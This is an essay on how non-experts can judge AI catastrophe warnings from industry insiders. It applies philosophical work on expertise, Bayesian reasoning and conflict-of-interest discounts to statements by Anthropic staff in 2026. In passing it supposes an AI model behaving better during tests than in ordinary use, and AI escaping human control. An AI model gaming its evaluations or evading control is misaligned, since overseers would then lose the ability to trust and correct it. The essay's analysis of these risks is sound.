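# How non-experts can rationally weigh AI risk warnings from industry insiders

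## What problem does a non-expert face when only insiders know the facts?

Many of the warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe come from insiders, people who work or have worked inside the organisations that build it and have seen facts that outsiders cannot. They know the newest systems best, but most of them also gain or lose something by being believed. A citizen, journalist or lawmaker who listens to them is what philosophers call a novice, someone who cannot judge the technical question directly and has to judge the people who speak about it.

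In September 2026 the public faced this problem when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, saying that the leading firms were gambling with human lives. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that two current employees agreed with him, and that sceptics had seen earlier warnings from AI companies as an attempt to make their products seem all-powerful. Outsiders could not check who was right because, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the large companies work with unreleased models weeks before anyone else sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead.

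### Blind trust and the choice between experts

The philosophical problem is much older than AI. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. A layperson has not investigated such matters, usually lacks the training to do so, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. But the layperson can have good reason to think that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig thought this enough to make the belief rational, and he accepted that it is therefore sometimes irrational to think for oneself. In his view, asking a second expert about the first does not make the layperson independent, because it only adds another person to rely on. In a later paper he called such trust "at least partially blind".

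Hardwig allowed an exception to deference that covers nearly everyone who speaks about AI. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues or giving way to pressure from them. He observed that these objections matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument on its merits. He offered little guidance on what to do next. When experts disagree, the layperson must either suspend belief or choose on an admittedly nonrational basis, and neither option is much use to a lawmaker who must vote soon.

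Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up Hardwig's problem and asked whether novices, while remaining novices, can justifiably give more credence to one of two rival experts. He thought they sometimes can, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have other reasons to think that one expert's case is better founded. In one of his examples, a man in a parked car with his eyes shut hears somebody describe the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. This changes what he should believe about the traffic, even though he has learned something new only about the speaker. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, likewise rejected the claim that laypeople have no evidence, but kept Hardwig's point that experts and laypeople alike depend on one another.

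Hardwig's and Goldman's positions are closer than the word "blind" suggests, since both have the novice reason about the expert instead of the subject. But Hardwig's advice to defer works only when the experts agree. Experts on AI don't, so a novice has to answer Goldman's question of which experts to trust. Goldman listed five sources of evidence that might help, including the experts' arguments and their track records, but he did not promise that any would be available in a given case.

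### When the expert has interests of their own

Goldman counted bias as one consideration among several. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero suspects that writers on expertise have understated it, and he builds his account around it. In what Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, calls a strategic expertise context, four conditions hold:

1. One party knows far less than the other about some subject, and both parties know this.
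2. The gap comes from the other party's expertise.
3. The interests of the expert and the non-expert do not fully line up.
4. The mismatch gives the non-expert at least some reason not to trust the expert completely.

Nothing here assumes that the expert is deceiving anyone. A visit to a doctor, a lawyer or a garage can meet all four conditions.

Many philosophers defend a default rule for testimony, on which a hearer may believe what a speaker asserts unless there is some special reason for doubt. The rule suits cases like a stranger giving directions, who has no motive to mislead. Guerrero argues that it fails in a strategic expertise context, because the hearer already has a special reason for doubt. The hearer also cannot rely on the general honesty of speakers, because people with something to sell sometimes assert what they doubt or merely hope is true, or choose true statements that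 leave a false impression. An expert is more likely to know the answer, but the hearer is less able to notice when an answer is implausible, and the expert knows that too. A hearer who believes an honest expert on their word alone is therefore lucky, since the hearer would have believed a dishonest expert's falsehood just as readily. Many philosophers hold that a belief that could so easily have been false is not knowledge.

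Guerrero concludes that the hearer should assess the speaker's competence, incentives and honesty before deciding whether to believe them, not that the hearer should disbelieve the expert. He also separates three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the speaker is an expert at all, and more of one than a rival. The second is whether the speaker believes what they are saying, and the third is whether this particular statement is likely to be true. The last two need separate answers, because a frightened engineer can be honest and mistaken, while an executive who wants only to impress investors may happen to be right.

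AI warnings clearly meet three of Guerrero's conditions. The second fits less neatly, because AI companies differ from the public in both skill and access. A computer science professor may have the skill to assess an unreleased model but no access to it, while a new employee with less training uses it every day. This weakens the usual remedy of getting a second opinion. A car owner can take the car to another garage, but a citizen who doubts an AI company's report about its next model cannot take the model to another expert.

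### Who is speaking, and what they have at stake

A stake is anything a speaker gains or loses by being believed. Guerrero points out that besides money, experts want to make a name for themselves, keep their power and prestige, and see their views spread. The same person may warn one day and reassure another, so it helps to list what they might gain or lose from each message.

| Speaker | Possible gain if people believe a warning | Possible gain if people believe a reassurance |
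|---|---|---|
| Executives | A name for powerful products and for candour; rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet | Customers, investors and a freer hand |
| Serving staff | Influence over the employer; bigger budgets for safety teams | Salary, the value of their shares, peace with colleagues |
| Former staff | A public name, a second career, vindication for having left | The value of any shares they kept; the good name of their own past work |
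| Academics | Grants and attention for research on AI risk | Industry funding; the standing of their earlier, calmer predictions |
| Campaigners | Members, donations and new laws | Attention for other harms, if those are their cause |
| Sceptical commentators | Very little, and perhaps an embarrassing retraction | Readers, and a reputation for not being fooled |

Anthropic's founders have very large financial stakes in the company. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put each founder's holding at about 240 million shares before the company went public. That holding would be worth nearly $20 billion at $83 a share, the price of November's sale according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which would greatly reduce their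 stakes, but the company's own filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

It is less clear whether a holding of that size would lead its owner to exaggerate the danger or understate it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company played the danger down in its filing for investors, mentioning the risk to human survival only briefly and trying to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, a non-expert cannot infer from the shares alone that an executive will exaggerate, because the incentive depends on the audience.

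The people who call the warnings marketing have stakes as well. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, dismisses the September warnings as criti-hype, meaning criticism that advertises a technology by exaggerating its power. His essay first appeared on the website of Pull the Plug, a movement that campaigns against the harms of AI. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, objects that it helps the industry attract investment. Jones and Lennard want the public to attend to present harms, which is more likely to happen if the public stops listening to the insiders. This stake doesn't make them wrong, just as Anthropic's share price doesn't make its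 staff wrong. Government officials who reassure the public can have a stake too. Huamani describes a Trump administration keen to win the AI race with China, and an official who has staked a policy on speed has a reason to hope that the dangers are small.

Some speakers belong in more than one row of the table. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work in developing AI, is an academic who left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about AI's dangers. Nearly everyone in the table has some stake, so a novice learns little from finding a speaker's stake without also knowing what the speaker is claiming.

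### Four kinds of claim

An insider's warning usually mixes claims about what the insider saw, what colleagues believe, what will happen, and what should be done. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), made the first three kinds in a few lines of his reply to Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to find one.

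The statement about the missing plan reports on work that Hubinger oversees. In Goldman's terms he is close to an eyewitness here, and a listener can check an eyewitness by asking whether he was there and in a position to see. His account of what colleagues believe also draws on access, though less securely, since anyone's impression of a large company depends on the colleagues they see most. The 10% is a forecast about the next decade, which no one has seen. Working at Anthropic gives a person better information for such a forecast but doesn't make them a proven forecaster.

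The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that the press assumes the makers of a technology must know best, and he cites the linguist Emily Bender's dismay at how news coverage decides who counts as an expert. This objection is fair when applied to predictions of extinction, but it is much weaker on whether Anthropic has a plan, because the person who runs the work knows the answer and Bender doesn't. Sceptics also dismiss insiders' warnings as marketing. That is often a claim about what insiders really believe, made by people who have less access to those beliefs than the insiders' colleagues do.

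Inside knowledge helps least with the question of what should be done, because the answer depends on how much risk people ought to bear and who should decide. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. The two insiders held broadly similar views of the danger but made opposite decisions about whether to go on working.

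Reassurances divide in the same way. "Our tests found nothing alarming" is a report, "this will turn out fine" is a forecast, and "no new law is needed" is advice.

### How far one statement should move a belief

Probability theory gives a rule for combining what a novice believed beforehand with what a speaker has just said. It works most simply in odds, the chance that a claim is true set against the chance that it is false, so that a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4:

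**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In these cases, the evidence is that this particular person made this particular statement.

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her car needs new brakes. One in five cars of that age and mileage does. That share is the base rate, meaning how often such a claim would be true before considering anything about the particular case, and it gives prior odds of 1 to 4. The mechanic, who earns money on every repair, recommends new brakes for 90% of the cars that need them and 30% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.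 Even though the mechanic profits from the repair, his recommendation more than doubles the probability that she needs new brakes, which gives her good reason to have them checked again.

If the mechanic recommended new brakes to 90% of all customers, whatever the state of their cars, the ratio would be 1 and his advice would leave her estimate at 20%. Her estimate wouldn't fall, because a worthless recommendation is no evidence that the brakes are sound. People who dismiss AI warnings as marketing often miss this. They argue that the companies would issue the warnings even if there were no danger, but this addresses only one of the two probabilities in the ratio. People who take the warnings at face value tend to consider only the other one, which is how likely insiders would be to speak up if the danger were real.

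Nobody has figures for AI like the mechanic's 90% and 30%, and people disagree widely about the prior odds. The rule is still useful for comparing claims, because one statement can have very different likelihood ratios for different claims. Hubinger would be very unlikely to say that Anthropic lacks a plan for superintelligence if it had one, because he would know about the plan and would be embarrassing his employer for nothing. His statement is therefore strong evidence that there is no plan. His figure for extinction is weaker evidence that extinction is coming. If a world heading for disaster and a safe one look much alike from inside the company in 2026, a sincere researcher in his job might say "over 10%" almost as readily in the safe world as in the other. How far the likelihood ratio rises above 1 depends on whether he has seen something there that would be less likely in the safe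 world, so asking him what he has seen is more useful than asking for another percentage.

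## Which signs of a trustworthy expert can a non-expert check?

If Hubinger described what he has seen inside Anthropic, most listeners could not tell whether it was alarming. A graph of test results means little to someone who has never run such a test. Listeners need signs that are easier to read than the evidence itself, and Goldman listed five places to look for them:

1. the arguments that rival experts give for their own views and against each other's;
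2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including the formal credentials they award;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

Agreement among experts adds little evidence if they have copied one another. The signs the public usually sees first are arguments, in television debates, and credentials, in the captions under people's names.

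### What a novice can learn from an argument

Goldman describes two ways an argument can justify a listener's belief. In direct argumentative justification, the listener has good reason to accept the premises, sees that they support the conclusion, and therefore accepts it. This seldom works for novices, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that they belong to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell whether they are true. Exoteric statements are those a novice can check. A statement in plain language can still be esoteric. For example, "This model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use" contains no technical terms, but hardly anyone outside the company could check it before the model's release.

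In indirect argumentative justification, the listener judges the person arguing. An expert shows what Goldman calls dialectical superiority if she offers a rebuttal every time her rival presents evidence and the rival never manages to answer. The listener cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but a likely explanation is that the first expert knows more, and someone who knows more is more likely to be right. Either inference can fail. Goldman gives even less weight to quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing much.

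*Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, by Thomas Grundmann, describes a German television debate in which fluency misled viewers. In January 2019, two professors debated whether low levels of nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit, harm health. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, was quick and argued memorably that if such small amounts were toxic, smokers, who inhale vastly more, would die within months. His opponent, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly, citing numbers and countless studies. Köhler came across as slightly more convincing, but he had never done research on nitrogen oxides. The epidemiologist had, and held the same view as the overwhelming majority of the relevant scientists. Viewers could have checked both the professors' research backgrounds and the majority view on Wikipedia.

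Grundmann concludes that skill in debate carries no substantial weight. If novices count replies, a quack can do as well as an expert, and if they try to judge whether the replies are good, they need the expertise they lack. Avitabile and Demichelis are more hopeful in *Expanding epistemic public trust*, arguing that the way experts engage in argument is crucial to whether laypeople can justifiably trust them. Grundmann is right about fluency, and AI debates give fluent speakers many opportunities to use it. A sceptic who says that anyone can unplug a computer has Köhler's advantage over a researcher trying to explain a test result. So does a campaigner who asks who would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. But non-experts can more easily judge whether a speaker responds to an objection than whether the response is good.

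### What a credential certifies

In Goldman's account, a degree or professional licence means that established members of a field judged that the holder had mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knew what they consider the basic facts. A credential is therefore a kind of agreement with the people who award it, and is no more reliable than their own expertise. Goldman cites a critique of the mental health profession by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found impressive credentials but doubtful expertise.

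A job at a leading AI company is also a credential. It shows that the people hiring thought the applicant could help build AI models, but they probably did not assess the applicant's skill at predicting catastrophes. A post on a safety team shows that other safety researchers thought well of the person's work, but this will not persuade a critic who doubts that the field's methods measure anything.

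Experts can also keep their credentials after losing their good judgement. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. *Misplaced trust in expertise* cites the Nobel laureate Luc Montagnier and Robert Malone, an early researcher on mRNA vaccines, who both promoted misconceptions about the Covid-19 vaccines during the pandemic. The paper calls such people rogue experts, meaning they have the relevant competence but systematically give unreliable advice. It suggests that they may be more dangerous to novices than outright fakes. Checking qualifications may expose a fake, but it won't expose a rogue expert, whose qualifications are real.

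Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel prize is strong evidence that he understands neural networks, the technology behind current AI, but weaker evidence that he is right about the risk of extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for work on the same technology, publicly dismissed such fears in 2023, so a novice cannot tell which of them is right by comparing prizes.

### How a claim becomes checkable

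Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, but to score an expert's past answers, a novice would have to know the right ones already. His solution was that a statement is esoteric, meaning that novices can't check it, only from a particular standpoint. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If someone repeatedly makes claims that others can't yet check and that turn out to be true, a novice can infer that this person has special knowledge, even without understanding it.

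The same reasoning applies to repairs. A customer who doesn't know how to fix an air conditioner can still tell when it works again. If the technician had to pick the right remedy from a great many, luck is an unlikely explanation for the repair. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

Warnings about AI differ in how soon anyone can check them. Non-experts can check a prediction that the next model will do a week of programming without help soon after the model's release. They can check a claim that a company's tests missed a dangerous ability if outsiders repeat the tests or the company's documents come out. If a forecast of human extinction comes true, the confirmation comes too late to be useful, and if the date passes safely, that doesn't prove wrong someone who gave it a 10% chance.

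Experts who get the easier predictions right may still get the hardest one wrong. Levy (2024) makes a similar point about mechanics in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. If a car's new brake pads work well, the driver learns that the mechanic is good at fitting brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In the same way, a model that works well shows that its builders can build models, but gives little evidence of whether they can judge how dangerous the next one will be.

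### Anderson's tests and the case of climate change

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) turned considerations like these into a checklist for anyone with a high-school education and access to the web. It covers a speaker's expertise, honesty and willingness to answer to other experts, and then whether the trustworthy experts agree. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* argues that policies based on complex science can still be democratic if citizens can judge whom to trust.

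She ranks expertise on a scale of eight levels, from lowest to highest:

1. laypeople;
2. people with a science degree, or a professional degree in a distant applied field;
3. scientists with a doctorate in another field;
4. scientists from another field with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics;
5. scientists with a doctorate in the field;
6. scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field;
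7. scientists whose findings other experts in the field recognise and build on;
8. leaders of the field, who may have won its major prizes or developed its standard methods.

The weight of a person's testimony rises with each level, and most steeply over the top three.

She tests honesty by checking for conflicts of interest, past scientific fraud, misleading statistics or quotations, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. She uses "epistemic responsibility" to mean answering to other experts. Speakers fail this test if they withhold data or methods for no good reason, avoid peer review, or take their ideas to the press before making their case to experts. Promoting crackpot theories on other subjects, or associating with people who do, also counts against them.

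Another failing is to keep repeating a claim without responding to a public refutation of it, which Anderson calls dialogic irrationality. In her example, someone who denies evolution says that no fossils show one species changing into another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this is no answer. But this test only detects a failure to engage, so the denier would have passed it by replying, wrongly, that two of the animals were reptiles.

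She tells laypeople to check for consensus in reviews of the published research, surveys of qualified experts, and statements by leading scientific bodies. She says they should accept a consensus even if a handful of scientists dissent, and suspend judgement until there is one.

The theory of human-caused climate change passes these tests easily. Anderson used only what a reader would find near the top of a simple web search, which meant Wikipedia and its links. One survey of the research literature found that 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In another, 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. Thirty-two national science academies endorsed the theory.

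She found that the evidence against the consensus was weaker than it first appeared. The Oregon Petition, which opposed the consensus, claimed 31,072 signatures, but only about 1,400 of the signers claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher. The two sides also responded differently to criticism. After critics attacked a reconstruction of past temperatures in 2003, one of the original researchers published corrected work using better data. A later investigation by the US National Academy of Sciences found errors in the original but confirmed its main result. People who rejected the consensus continued to allege fraud even after the correction and the investigation.

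AI catastrophe is a much harder case, because there is no settled consensus for a web search to find. Anderson would then advise suspending judgement, but that does not mean treating the risk as zero. For example, a driver who doesn't know whether a bridge is sound may still choose another road.

Anderson's tests of responsibility also work less well when companies hold the evidence. A company that refuses to share details of a model may be hiding the model's weaknesses or keeping a dangerous tool away from criminals. Anderson penalises secrecy only when there is no good reason for it, and a novice often can't tell whether there is one. Her rule against going to the press first is a similar problem for employees with a warning, who may be unable to put their case to outside experts if their employer controls the data. Applied strictly, the rule would count against some of the people whose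 evidence the public most needs.

Many people misjudged even the easy case. In a 2010 poll, 48% of Americans thought the seriousness of global warming was exaggerated, up from 30% in 2006. Anderson blames misleading news coverage, social circles in which everyone agrees, and people's tendency to trust experts whose conclusions suit their values. She thinks citizens can use the tests but often don't.

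### Who is an expert on AI catastrophe?

Anderson's ranking assumes that everyone knows which field a question belongs to, but the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe belongs to several. People who build models know most about what the systems can do and how fast they are improving. Safety researchers study whether training makes a system do what people intend, and how it fails. Forecasters know how often confident predictions come true and have practice estimating probabilities. Social scientists study how companies, armies and regulators behave under pressure, which affects whether anyone would release a dangerous system and whether anyone would stop it.

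An invented example shows why no one of them can answer the whole question. Suppose builders put the chance that AI far more capable than people will arrive at 80%, and safety researchers put the chance that it would then escape control at 30%. Suppose also that social scientists can say only that the chance of people failing to contain it lies somewhere between 5% and 80%. The chance of catastrophe is the product of the three:

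**lowest estimate: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.2%**

**highest estimate: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 19.2%**

The gap between a 1% risk and a 19% risk is large, and all of it comes from the step that people understand least. Even if builders became much better at predicting what AI will be able to do, that gap might not narrow.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgement on a question outside their competence, relying on their own assessment of it. A builder who gives an overall probability of catastrophe is trespassing to some degree, and so is one who promises that everything will be fine. But it can be hard to tell who is trespassing. Levy discusses William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate. Climate science needs physicists, so being a physicist doesn't make him a trespasser. Assessing AI risk also requires people from many fields, so a novice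 does better to ask each of them about the part they know than to argue over who is the real expert.

There may be no real expert on the whole question of AI risk. According to Goldman, someone who knows slightly more than everyone else about a subject is not an expert unless they also know a substantial number of truths about it. Grundmann illustrates this with the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who was an expert in his time although a schoolchild now knows things about the solar system that he didn't. Grundmann's other example, Franz Gall, claimed to read personality from the shape of the skull and was never an expert, because nobody can do that competently.

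Research on how people acquire expertise gives some reason to put forecasts of AI catastrophe closer to Gall's case. According to *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, true experts develop only where cues are reliably linked to outcomes and people have the opportunity to learn those links. Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, reports that experts do better than novices in meteorology and chess but generally not in long-term political forecasting or financial advice. The empirical studies he cites attribute the difference to direct feedback, which only some fields provide. AI researchers get daily feedback on how their models behave, but nobody has had any on human extinction. This is equally a reason to doubt confident warnings and confident reassurances.

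Goldman also allows for a weaker kind of expert, who knows the evidence and arguments on a question and what leading researchers think of them, but may not have the right answer. Many people have this kind of expertise on AI risk, both worried and calm. They can tell a novice which arguments specialists still take seriously and where specialists disagree, even if their own forecasts deserve much less weight.

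*Misplaced trust in expertise* holds that reliable experts mark their uncertain claims as uncertain. A novice can therefore check whether an AI insider separates observation from speculation. An old mistake about Mars shows how a novice can accept one part of an expert's testimony without accepting another. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli saw what looked like straight lines across the planet. They were an illusion, but the paper treats his report as reasonable by the standards of the time. Percival Lowell, relying on the same observations, insisted that intelligent aliens had dug irrigation channels, and trained astronomers of his own day recognised that the evidence didn't support this.

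### Can novices use these signs at all?

Levy accepts that the signs separate good experts from bad ones, but he denies that novices can apply them well enough in the disputes where they most need help. Polished spokespeople for an industry can outperform real scientists in debate. Judging whether experts have relied on each other too much requires knowing how much reliance is normal in their field. In long-running disputes, both sides have people with excellent credentials, and each side disputes the other's track record. Since even real experts become unreliable when they judge matters outside their field, Levy thinks that novices who try to settle experts' disputes are trespassing too. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, likewise argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

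Levy thinks people decide whom to believe by extending the trust they already have. Someone who thinks universities are corrupt, for example, will not trust a professor. The signs therefore do little for people who start by trusting the wrong sources. He proposes that philosophers give up on the novice's problem and work on the novice's surroundings, so that reliable sources become easier to recognise. When towns grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, trade associations and stock exchanges helped buyers judge which sellers to trust, and he wants something similar for information.

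Levy is persuasive about climate change, where deniers have had decades to learn how to look like experts. He reasons that if a sign could easily settle a dispute, people would already have used it and the dispute would be over. This argument is less convincing for AI, where new claims appear every month and many people haven't yet made the easy checks. An easy check can be useful even if a head of state has missed it. Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, recounts that in 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, decided that pregnant women with HIV should not receive the drug AZT, citing a large scientific literature on its dangers. The sociologist Harry Collins argues that anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that most of the critical papers were out of date and that new ones were extremely rare. One leading critic also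 claimed that nobody had ever proved HIV exists. Levy could answer that such a search works only for people who already trust medical journals, but many people do.

Levy also sets a high standard by asking whether a novice can use the signs to decide which expert to believe, but a sign can do less than that and still be useful. Suppose 80% of reliable speakers respond directly to objections and 60% of unreliable ones do. A direct response then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.33 (80/60), which would raise a novice's confidence that a speaker is reliable from 50% to 57%. Several weak signs can add up to a stronger case, but only if they are independent, and one course of media training might produce three of them at once.

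His alternative would require somebody to decide which sources deserve a wider audience, and that person would face the novice's problem too. Levy acknowledges the danger of giving that power to governments or companies. Better institutions would help, but a lawmaker who has to vote next month cannot wait for them.

Grundmann offers novices a simpler method: trust that science, when it is working properly, admits only people with at least minimal competence, and follow the consensus among them. This would have given viewers of the nitrogen oxide debate the right answer. It helps much less with AI, because there is no consensus to follow and because companies choose many of the people with the best access for their own purposes.

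Track records have a separate problem, which arises even when everyone can see them. Huang, in *Track Records*, ran a computer simulation in which scientists try to work out how often a coin lands heads. In each round they toss the coin and predict the next result. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, each prediction earns this score:

**score = 1 − (predicted chance of heads − result)²**

A scientist who gives heads a 30% chance scores 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads. The average of a scientist's scores is their track record. All the scientists can see all the track records, and they move their estimates towards those of the scientists with the best records.

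This made the group less accurate than a group in which nobody listened to anyone else. Early on, some scientists had good records through luck, and the others copied them. After that, their estimates were so similar that it was hard to tell from the records who was more accurate. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who says 72% scores on average only 0.0004 less per toss than someone who says 70%. When the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting the records, the group became much more accurate.

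Huang modelled scientists who learn from each other, so her result does not apply directly to a citizen who only listens. She also discusses a similar model, by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which people learn more slowly whom to consult and the group does well. Her simulation is a good reason to distrust short track records, which most AI forecasters have. Someone who correctly predicted one surprising advance may have been lucky, and gaining a large following afterwards does not make luck less likely.

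### The signs applied to AI warnings

Novices can still learn something from each sign if they know what it would take to fake it. The table lists Goldman's five sources of evidence, the signs of honesty and openness that Anderson looks for, and whether experts say how uncertain they are.

| Sign | What it can show about an AI warning | How a speaker can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to objections | The speaker knows the critics' case and is willing to engage with it | Media training and a stock of quick analogies |
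| Agreement of other experts | Several people reached the same view, if they did so separately | Collecting signatures from people outside the field or from followers |
| Credentials and appraisals | Specialists thought the speaker good at building or studying AI | Using a prize or job title from one field to speak about another |
| Interests | Which way the speaker may be tempted to shade the truth | Hiding a stake, or advertising a small sacrifice while keeping a larger gain |
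| Track record | The speaker has been right about things that others could not yet check | Making many vague predictions and mentioning only the successes |
| Fair treatment of opponents | The speaker can make the case without distorting the other side's | Being generous to weak critics and ignoring strong ones |
| Openness to other experts | Someone else could find a mistake in the evidence | Releasing favourable results and citing security as the reason for withholding the rest |
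| Marked uncertainty | The speaker separates what they saw from what they infer | Attaching the same disclaimer to every claim |

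## How much should a stake in the outcome discount a warning?

Knowing the direction of a speaker's possible bias doesn't tell a listener how much to discount the warning. Goldman settles only the easy case, in which a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the rival is, and nothing else to go on. The novice should then trust the rival more. In arguments about AI, both sides usually have something to gain. The listener then has to go back to the likelihood ratio, because a stake matters only if it changes how likely the speaker is to warn when the danger is real or when it isn't.

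### One warning from three speakers

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's next AI model has some dangerous ability, which is odds of 1 to 19. A campaigner, whose group gains members when people are alarmed, would have an 80% chance of warning if the model had the ability and a 40% chance if it didn't. A sales manager, whose bonus depends on calm customers, would have a 30% chance of warning if the model had the ability and a 3% chance if it didn't. A columnist who writes about doom whatever the facts would have a 50% chance of warning either way. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for real speakers.

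If the sales manager warns, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.03, or 10:

**posterior odds = 1/19 × 10 = 10/19, a probability of about 34%**

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Sales manager | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 34% | 3.7% |
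| Columnist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5% | 5% |

The campaigner is much more likely than the manager to speak up about a real danger, but the campaigner's warning is weaker evidence because the campaigner would often give one even if there were no danger.

Silence is stronger evidence when it comes from the campaigner than when it comes from the manager, the reverse of how their warnings compare. The manager would stay silent 70% of the time if the danger were real and 97% of the time if it weren't, so the manager's silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.72 and lowers the listener's estimate only from 5% to 3.7%. The campaigner's silence would lower it to 1.7%. The public therefore learns more when a group that readily raises the alarm examines a model and has no complaints than when a sales department says nothing. This holds only if the listener knows that the speaker had a chance to look and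 was free to talk.

The manager's result depends heavily on the chance of a false alarm, the smallest number in the table. If that chance were 0.06 instead of 0.03, the warning would raise the estimate to 21% instead of 34%. Listeners are unlikely to know such a small number accurately, so they should be wary of treating any reluctant witness's warning as decisive.

The same arithmetic shows what a stake does to a single speaker. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, use a formula of this kind for research papers. Suppose an unbiased study reports an effect 80% of the time when the effect exists and 5% of the time when it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 16. Now suppose that the author's stake turns 30% of the results that would have been negative into positive ones:

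**chance of a positive report if the effect exists: 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.86**

**chance of a positive report if it does not: 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.335**

The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.6. The stake hardly changes how often the study reports a real effect, but it makes a false report almost seven times as likely. A reader who started at 5% would reach 46% after the unbiased study and only 12% after the biased one. A reader who started at 50% would reach 94% and 72%. There is therefore no standard percentage to subtract for a conflict of interest, because the same bias lowers a reader's confidence much more when the claim seemed improbable to begin with, as the claim that AI could kill everyone does to many people.

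### When a stake justifies ignoring someone

People who dismiss a warning because its source has a stake are treating every such source like the columnist. Guerrero says a listener should give testimony no weight if they know that the speaker is paid to make the claim, that the payment is the only reason for making it, and that the payer would want people to believe it whether or not it was true. He adds that most cases are much muddier. An employee may profit from a warning and also have seen something alarming.

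If a speaker would be equally likely to give a warning with or without the danger, like the mechanic who recommends new brakes to everyone, the warning leaves the estimate at 5%. To justify a lower estimate, a sceptic would have to show that the speaker is more likely to warn when there is no danger. This could be true if, for example, a company with a weak product had more reason to boast that it was dangerously powerful than a company with a strong one. If the chance of a warning were 0.4 with the danger and 0.5 without it, the warning would lower the estimate to about 4%. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't by itself show that a warning is more likely without the danger, because a company with a dangerous product might have the same motive.

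### How much can words convey if lying is free?

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a model in which a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both of them. The sender can lie without penalty, and the receiver can't check the message. Economists call this cheap talk.

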